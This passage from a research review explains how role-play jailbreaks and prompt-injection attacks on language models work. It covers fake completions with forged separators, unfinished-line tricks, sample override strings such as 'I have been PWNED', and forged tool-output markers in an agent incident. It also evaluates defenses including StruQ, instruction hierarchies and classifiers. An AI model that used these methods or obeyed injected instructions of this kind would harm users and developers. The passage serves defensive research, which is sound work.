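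StrongREJECT had the highest accuracy of the eight, but it recognized only about a quarter of the complete answers. Huang and colleagues' standard is also demanding, since half of a dangerous procedure may still help someone, so their 22% is better read as the share of complete answers than as the share of harmful ones. Still, it suggests that success rates based on non-refusal, or on a judge that errs toward "unsafe," can overstate how often a model gives usable information by several times.

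### Separating the story from the continuation

None of these studies separates the effect of continuation from the effect of fiction. The work on incomplete prompts uses unfinished text without a story, while Ntais and the Icaro group mostly use stories or roles in complete prompts. A test that separated the two effects would put the same request in four forms: a plain question, an unfinished sentence, a request for a whole scene, and a scene that breaks off.

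Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) come closest to such a test in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and answer format, then tried every combination on four open-weight models. The parts worked best together. With no persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points, though there was less room left for an increase.

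Chowdhury and colleagues used professional scenarios, such as a military intelligence briefing, so their figures may not apply to a villain's speech. Their prompts also included a cue to begin the answer, but they never varied that cue on its own.

They also looked inside the models to see what the frame changes. For plain requests, they calculated the average difference $r$ between a model's internal state on harmful requests and on matched harmless ones. They then calculated the same difference $\delta$ for the role-play versions and measured how much of the original remained:

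$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A $\rho$ near 1 means the model separates harmful from harmless as strongly as it did without the role play, and a value near 0 means this separation has almost disappeared. In three of the models, when role play overcame a refusal, $\rho$ was still 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the role play, $\rho$ where the answer begins was 0.26 to 0.30. The role play apparently weakens the link between detecting harm and refusing more than it hides the harm from the model. That fits the competing-objectives account better than the idea that the model fails to understand a disguised request.

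### Protecting users without refusing fiction

A crime novelist and an attacker may send the same opening. A model that refuses to write any villain's speech will stop some attacks, but it will also be useless to the novelist, who usually needs menace and plausibility rather than a working method. In Ntais's test, GPT-4 wrote code that lacked detail. Ntais calls this a partial safeguard, and it is close to what a thriller requires.

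Defenses against the frame can make models refuse harmless requests too. Chowdhury and colleagues edited four models' internal states to cancel the effect of the scenario, and harmful compliance fell in all four when the prompt had no persona. But the same kind of edit raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, which came close to refusing any request that used the frame.

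Training examples can teach a model to distinguish harmful requests inside stories from harmless fiction. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* introduced a training set of 262,000 prompt-response pairs that includes both harmful and harmless prompts, some written as direct requests and others in the elaborate style of a jailbreak. The researchers found that a model needed all four types to resist attacks without refusing too much. For fiction, the elaborate but harmless examples are the important ones, because they train the model not to treat a story as a warning sign in itself.

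Another option is to let the model write and have a classifier, a separate model that sorts text, check the result. In principle this suits fiction well, since a recipe for something dangerous is as harmful in a character's dialogue as in a manual, and the classifier can pass a scene without one. In Ntais's test, Llama 3's filter, Meta's Llama Guard 4, acted too late to do this reliably. Holding back each passage until the classifier has checked it would solve that problem but delay the output.

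The classifier also has to recognize harmful content when it is mixed with other material. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, a judging method built on Llama Guard detected none of the 73 complete answers. The researchers attribute this to the irrelevant material that jailbreaks add to an answer, and a story adds a lot of it.

Zhu and colleagues tested a stronger system, the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic runs on its more capable models. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts and had the classifier score each prompt and answer together. Most jailbreaks almost never got through. The strongest, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got through 92% to 100% of the time. It needs no story, because it uses an automated search to find text that misleads the classifier when placed before the request. The test used only harmful biology prompts, so it doesn't measure how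 often the classifier would block a novelist.

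## Completion tricks in prompt injection

Safety training and output classifiers target harmful content, but a prompt injection often contains none. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that uses a model to rate résumés from 1 to 10. An applicant adds a line in tiny type with the instruction to print 10. That output is harmless, but the attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction instead of rating the résumé.

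The applicant in this example never uses the company's application. This is indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in an email, document or web page that the application later reads for someone else. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. In direct injection, the attacker types into the application. In both cases, the model receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's text together and has to distinguish them.

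### Two ways to derail a translator

HackAPrompt's first challenge was to make a translation bot print "I have been PWNED." If an attacker tries this with an unfinished line, including more of the phrase makes the rest easier to predict but leaves less for the model to write. A line ending with "I have been" may lead the model to add only "PWNED," which wouldn't meet the challenge. Schulhoff and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this problem, the "fill in the blank" attack, which supplies most of the phrase, asks the model to predict the missing letters, and then asks for the whole phrase.

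The other way is a fake completion. Chen and colleagues reproduce a successful contest entry that starts with an English greeting and its labeled Spanish translation. After a separator, the entry continues with a statement that the model is now an echo bot and the phrase it should write. The attacker doesn't have to tell the model to disobey the developer, because the developer's instruction appears to have been carried out.

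A fake completion still contains a command, which could be to print a phrase or to forward an email. An attacker who instead leaves a line unfinished for the model to continue doesn't need a command, but this mainly controls what the model writes next.

Two of HackAPrompt's terms are easy to confuse with these. A "context continuation" attack adds a request to the existing task. If the application summarizes news articles, the attacker might add "and say a bad word," which leaves no text unfinished. A "context termination" attack ends the current task so that another can begin. In Schulhoff and colleagues' example, the application is supposed to say something nice about a topic. The attacker supplies the topic (rocks) and the compliment, then proposes a game of repeat-after-me. This example uses a fake completion, but a row of dashes can also suggest that a task has ended, without supplying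 an answer. Chen and colleagues use "completion attack" to mean only a fake completion.

### How PIAtlas classifies them

In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how their text is built, regardless of the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. For a fixed request, PIAtlas lists six things an attacker could change to make a model comply: the wording of the instruction, its apparent source, how readable it is to a filter, the reason given for complying, the situation presented to the model, and the form of the response. Each corresponds to a class, and one attack can belong to several.

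They classify the unfinished sentence as a constraint on the response and call it "seeded continuation." They classify the fake completion as forged structure, along with imitation system messages and counterfeit tool results. A story to be continued can count as both a seeded continuation and a fictional situation.

The bare unfinished sentence is hard to classify. Damianakis and Psounis list "text completion as instruction" under seeded continuation, which they define as an explicit instruction to continue from given words. HackAPrompt's half-sentence about breaking into cars contains no such instruction, so anyone applying the definition strictly would leave it out and undercount the form that the 2023 name describes.

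### How common the two classes are

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into one of 444,498 distinct attack instructions to see which constructions attackers use. They had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 of the instructions, of which 4,663 were templates from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 were sampled from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get malicious emails past the defenses of a simulated email assistant.

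Constraints on the response appeared in 8.4% of the benchmark templates and 11.8% of the competition sample, while forged structure appeared in 35.3% of the templates and 75.6% of the sample. One of the researchers labeled 300 records without seeing the model's labels, and correcting for the differences between the two sets of labels barely changes the gap in forged structure. The gap in response constraints is much less certain because the corrected shares, 7.9% and 12.6%, have overlapping margins of error.

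These percentages don't measure how common completion attacks are, because the first class also includes demands for a particular format and bans on apologizing, and the second also includes fake system labels. The model's labels cover only the parent categories of seeded continuations and fake completions, so even the released data don't count these techniques separately.

The benchmark shares also depend heavily on benchmark design. Agent Security Bench, for example, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates because it combines five standard wrappers with 400 tool names. Two of those wrappers use forged structure, and they account for 800 templates, about half of the benchmark templates in that class.

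A popular construction doesn't necessarily work. Only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions and 4.9% of those in a 2024 capture-the-flag contest achieved their goal. The combined rate was 2.2%. Damianakis and Psounis don't break these rates down by class. Their LLMail-Inject sample also over-represents submissions that got the assistant to use its email tool, so the 75.6% figure may not hold for everything contestants tried.

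The labels are more useful for showing what benchmarks leave out. Researchers test defenses for AI agents on Agent Security Bench, AgentDojo, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, all of which include forged structure. The first three contain no response constraints, and InjecAgent has them in about 1% of its templates. A defense can therefore score well on all four without being tested on an unfinished line.

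Attacks on real products show a similar pattern. Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found forged structure in five and response constraints in two. Those two dictated the format or wording of the output and did not leave a line unfinished. The closest to a fake completion was an attack on the agent OpenClaw, which the security company HiddenLayer disclosed in February 2026. A web page contained an imitation of the marker that ends a tool's output, followed by a forged user message and forged agent reasoning to request a shell command. Thirteen incidents are too few to establish how often attackers use either trick, and in many of them the clever part was hiding the text from people.

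### Reserving the separators

A fake completion works because the attacker can write the same separators as the application. Chen and colleagues compare this to early payphones, which sent control signals and callers' voices over the same line, so callers could get free calls by imitating a control tone with a toy whistle. Their defense, StruQ, has two parts.

The first is a program that processes the input before it reaches the model. It marks the instruction, the data and the start of the answer with reserved tokens that do not occur in ordinary text, and deletes any text in the data that would produce one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one such string can join the characters around it into another.

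The second part is training. The researchers leave half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they hide an extra instruction in the data of every example that comes with data. Some of these hidden instructions follow a fake completion:

$$\left(p_j,\; d_j \,\|\, s_{\text{resp}} \,\|\, r' \,\|\, s_{\text{inst}} \,\|\, p_i \,\|\, d_i\right) \longrightarrow r_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the real instruction, $d_j$ is its data, and $\|$ joins pieces of text. The attacker's text follows: a fake separator $s_{\text{resp}}$, a fake answer $r'$, another separator $s_{\text{inst}}$, and a new instruction $p_i$ with its own data $d_i$. The model learns to output $r_j$, the correct answer to the real instruction. The fake answer must differ from $r_j$, because otherwise the model learns to copy its input.

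Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. The attacker's goal was to make the model print "Hacked!"

| Attack | Llama, no defense | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, no defense | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake completion, real separators | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake completion, unrelated separators | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
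| Automated search by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Automated search using the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Without a defense, the fake completion succeeded about eight times as often as the direct order. Adding an order to ignore earlier instructions, along with extra blank space, lowered its success rate to 71% on Llama and 83% on Mistral. The unfinished sentences that Rao and colleagues tested were no better than a direct order on any model, so the two tricks shouldn't be assumed to be equally strong. But the setups differ too much for a direct comparison, and Chen and colleagues put the injection at the end of short inputs, where it is most likely to work.

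The imitation didn't have to be exact. Separators with a typo still worked 85% of the time on undefended Llama and 91% on undefended Mistral. The filter doesn't catch most misspelled separators, but after StruQ's training they succeeded at most 1% of the time. Defenses added to the prompt were much weaker. Telling undefended Llama not to follow instructions in the data left the success rate at 83%, and repeating the real task after the data left it at 39%.

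StruQ had little effect on the quality of the models' ordinary answers. But it protects only applications where the developer can separate instructions from data, and it isn't designed to stop jailbreaks. In a chat window, the user's unfinished sentence is part of the instructions the model is supposed to follow.

The two automated searches show where StruQ's training stopped generalizing. They tailor the injected text to each task, which StruQ's training examples do not. One search produced an instruction to begin the answer with the target word. StruQ's training examples did not deliberately include injections like this, which constrain the response.

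### Ranking instructions and limiting agents

Later training methods still separate instructions from data. SecAlign (2025), which shares two authors with StruQ, uses preference optimization. It trains a model to favor an output that answers the real instruction over one that obeys the injected instruction.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the separation to more than two levels. The model learns to prioritize the developer's system message over the user's message, and the user's message over text from tools. Chen and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a generalization of StruQ and report that OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. The hierarchy should help against a command planted in a web page if the model can tell where the command came from, but forged structure attacks that ability. Chang, Jun and Lee found in *ChatInject* (2026), cited by Damianakis and Psounis, that imitation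 chat-template markers in a tool's output can override the ranking.

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Schulhoff and colleagues note that an application that classifies text can return only the label, so no injection can make it display an arbitrary phrase. An attacker could still make it return the wrong label, and this restriction can't be applied to a translator, which has to return free text. For agents, developers can restrict which actions the model may take and where data may flow, whatever the model outputs. Such limits work even when a fake completion goes unrecognized, but an attacker can still trick the model into misusing the actions it is allowed to take. According to Damianakis and Psounis, practitioners assume that no training makes an agent safe if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send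 information out.

### Tests by attackers who adapt

An adaptive test lets the attacker observe a defense and revise the attack, as StruQ's two automated searches did. Defenses that rely on training have also done poorly in more recent tests. Damianakis and Psounis cite *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), in which Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train attackers that defeated such defenses. Damianakis and Psounis also report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly since late 2025 that prompt injection can be contained but not solved in practice.

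Damianakis and Psounis ran their own preliminary test on newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 27B. A language model that knew the user's task and the attacker's goal repeatedly revised injections from AgentDojo. They report that it eventually succeeded on a high share of tasks, but don't give the figure. They conclude that testing a model only against a benchmark's fixed injections understates its vulnerability. The attacker in this test knew more than most real attackers would. The results also aren't broken down by class of attack, so they don't show whether fake completions or unfinished lines still work on these models.
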